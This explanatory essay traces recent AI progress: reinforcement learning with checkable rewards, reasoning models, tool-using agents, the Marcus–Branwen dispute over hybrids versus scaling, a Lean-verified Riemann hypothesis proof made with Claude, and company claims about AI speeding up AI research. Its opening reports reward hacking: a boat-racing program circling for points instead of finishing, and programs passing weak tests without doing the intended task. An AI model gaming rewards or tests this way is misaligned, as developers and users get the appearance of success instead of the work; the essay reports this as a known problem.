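A model trained to score well with a reward model may do so in ways its developers didn't intend. The publication Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

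In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid a doubtful judge by giving the model problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests, and using a simple program to check whether it succeeded. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are right, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each correct attempt counts as 0.75 better than average and each wrong one as 0.25 worse. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

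People had to collect the problems and build the checkers, but they didn't have to write down how to solve the problems. If the tests are weak, a program can earn a reward by passing them without doing what it was meant to do.

The central idea is as old as reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero had already learned chess from wins and losses alone. According to Transformer, the practice refines how a model reasons over what it learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it about the world from scratch. It therefore needs a good pretrained model to start from, which makes it another old idea that scale had made practical. It also needed a lot of new work, because ordinary programming tasks don't come with rules and scoring as board games do.

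### Reasoning before answering

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If a user asks for only the answer to 47 × 86, the model must produce the first digit without writing any intermediate steps. If it can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760, that 47 × 6 is 282 and that the two add up to 4,042, each step is easy, and the model can use the earlier results in later steps. Cotra compared answering immediately to taking an exam live on television, with no chance to go back.

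Until 2024, developers mostly got models to reason step by step by asking for it in the prompt. OpenAI's o1, released that September, combined this reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning, a checker assessed the result, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. This could include trying a different approach or checking an earlier step, even if no person had demonstrated either. The published curves showed that scores rose with more training and with longer reasoning.

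The method was a new combination of two familiar parts. It also lets a developer have a model reason at great length, keep only the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them, so some of the compute a company uses to produce answers also produces training data. The next model may then solve the same problems with much less reasoning.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counted all this as scaling. In a comment that Willison (2024) reproduces, he conceded that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had, so reports of a "wall" were true in a very narrow sense. But he thought people now had to count the compute a model uses after training as well, and that progress had, if anything, become faster. Sutskever later said he wouldn't call much the same development scaling. They agreed that it used a lot of compute but disagreed about whether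 the compute was the important thing about it.

It is hard to isolate reasoning's contribution because new releases tend to change the base model, the later training and the test settings together. A proper comparison would give one base model the same budget with and without reasoning, and repeat the experiment over several model generations. The few companies that could pay for this have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

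### Tools and running code

A language model can't run a program, but it can write a request to run one. The software around it recognises the request, runs the code and adds the output to the model's input, and the model continues writing. If the task is to multiply two 20-digit numbers, the model only has to write a line of Python, which will compute the product exactly. Web searches and file editing work the same way. A system that repeats this cycle until the task is finished is called an agent.

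Calculators and programming languages are old, reliable, symbolic tools. The neural network can turn a vague request into exact code and detect when the output looks wrong, which these tools cannot do. Developers now train these abilities, for instance by rewarding a model when its code passes a test.

Auto-GPT, an early agent from 2023, used much the same basic cycle as later agents but performed poorly. Cotra reported that it kept finding reasons to do more research and hardly ever decided that it had done enough. Later agents can finish tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so most of the improvement presumably came from better models. But GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score jumped after a change of harness, which shows that the software around a model can also make a very large difference.

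Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, later led pretraining for Google's Gemini 3. Air Street Press' *AI progress, after 2025* quotes him as saying, "We're not really building a model anymore. We're building a system."

### The quarrel over credit

Marcus regards tools and symbolic checkers as proposals from his own side that others adopted late and without acknowledgement. He has a case, because in 2022 he called for neural networks that work together with programs that operate on variables by fixed rules. A model that writes Python for an interpreter to run fits that description quite well, and few advocates of scaling had proposed adding an interpreter.

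Branwen had answered this kind of argument in November 2022, in an online exchange about Cicero, Meta's program for the board game *Diplomacy*. Players of *Diplomacy* negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so a program has to plan and persuade. Cicero combined a language model with a planning engine and filters that removed bad messages. Marcus and Davis presented it as a neurosymbolic success. Branwen objected that people can always improve a large network by adding hand-built parts. If every such improvement counts as a success for hybrid systems, he argued, the theory fits any result and so predicts nothing. He expected larger and simpler systems to outperform each hybrid within a few years. He also pointed out that Cicero's filters removed only 15.5 percent of messages, and that its language model would have been among the largest in the world three years earlier.

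Branwen's opponent, an AI safety researcher, replied that both theories could explain Cicero equally well. Branwen had cited comparisons in which newer designs lost their advantage once researchers controlled for compute and data. The safety researcher answered that such comparisons can't show how much cleverness went into keeping the trend going.

Branwen was right that a success is weak evidence for a theory if its supporters would have claimed it either way. But he suggested that Cicero would count for the other side only if its makers could have built it with the methods of 2015. That test is too strict, because Marcus has always wanted hybrids that include modern neural networks. And an advocate who counts any system with a large network as a success for scaling makes the mistake Branwen complained about.

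Marcus also sometimes claims too much. When writing about Altman's bet on a new architecture, he cited Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and a delay to Meta's latest model as further signs that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling. But both problems could have many causes unrelated to scaling.

### A test case: the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that it was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program at the centre of Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's community certified the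 proof as correct the day after its release.

Lean's checker is pure symbol manipulation, and it was essential here because a person reading the proof's 17 million lines at ten seconds each would need more than five years without breaks. Claude could have produced the same lines without a checker, but nobody would have had good reason to believe them. Marcus can therefore fairly call the combination a hybrid and say that the symbolic half made the proof trustworthy.

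An advocate of scaling can point out that computer proof checkers have existed since the 1960s and Lean since 2013. Mathematicians could have used them on the Riemann hypothesis at any time, and no proof appeared. In the years before 2026, the neural network changed much more than the checker. Lean has no special strategy for conjectures about primes, although it comes with a large library of mathematics that people wrote by hand.

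To divide the credit properly, somebody would have to test the same version of Claude on the same budget with and without Lean. Lean may only have certified a proof that Claude had already worked out, which would add confidence in the proof. But if Claude used Lean throughout to discard false steps, Lean was also part of the search, and the result would be much better evidence for hybrids. Claude also had human help. Alpöge, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

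Another proof from the same autumn suggests that experts can check an argument without a computer when it is short enough to follow. An internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain algorithms can be, and the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof for a paper in October 2026.

One of the five tasks that Marcus thought AI would not manage by 2029 was turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. He made no exception for hybrids, and he would hardly have chosen that task if he had expected a language model joined to a proof checker to work this well so soon. He could reasonably reply that he expected companies to ignore hybrids for longer than they did, but his forecast was still wrong, even though the proof supports the design he favoured.

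Branwen's hypothesis fits this result a little better, since it implies that larger networks will keep acquiring more sophisticated abilities. But Branwen didn't say how large a network would have to be to prove a theorem like this, or whether it would need a checker. His expectation that simpler systems will overtake hybrids can be tested, though. A later model would have to produce error-free proofs of this length and difficulty without using a checker, although mathematicians would presumably still verify the finished proofs in Lean.

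### What the companies say drives progress

In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

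A few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, calling it a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug the next ones, although it often suggests an AI that redesigns itself without people.

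The two statements don't quite contradict each other. If each further advance takes more work than the last, AI might be doing a large share of that work while the index still rises at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing changes since October, or using a broader definition. The difference is weak evidence in any case, because a company has reasons to overstate AI's contribution to investors, who like to hear that it is speeding up research, and to understate it to regulators, who may find that alarming.

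OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports the company's own measurements of how much its staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how many lines of code change, along with an index of model ability. It describes the agents' performance as uneven. Most of the figures measure activity, and a laboratory can run twice as many experiments without learning more, so the index is the most relevant.

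The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic and comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress went from 1 unit a month to 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit.

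That result is uncertain, though striking for a dispute about compute. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the redactions, and added that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

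Speeding up researchers is also far from replacing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) describes early results from a new test called InnovationEval and concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.
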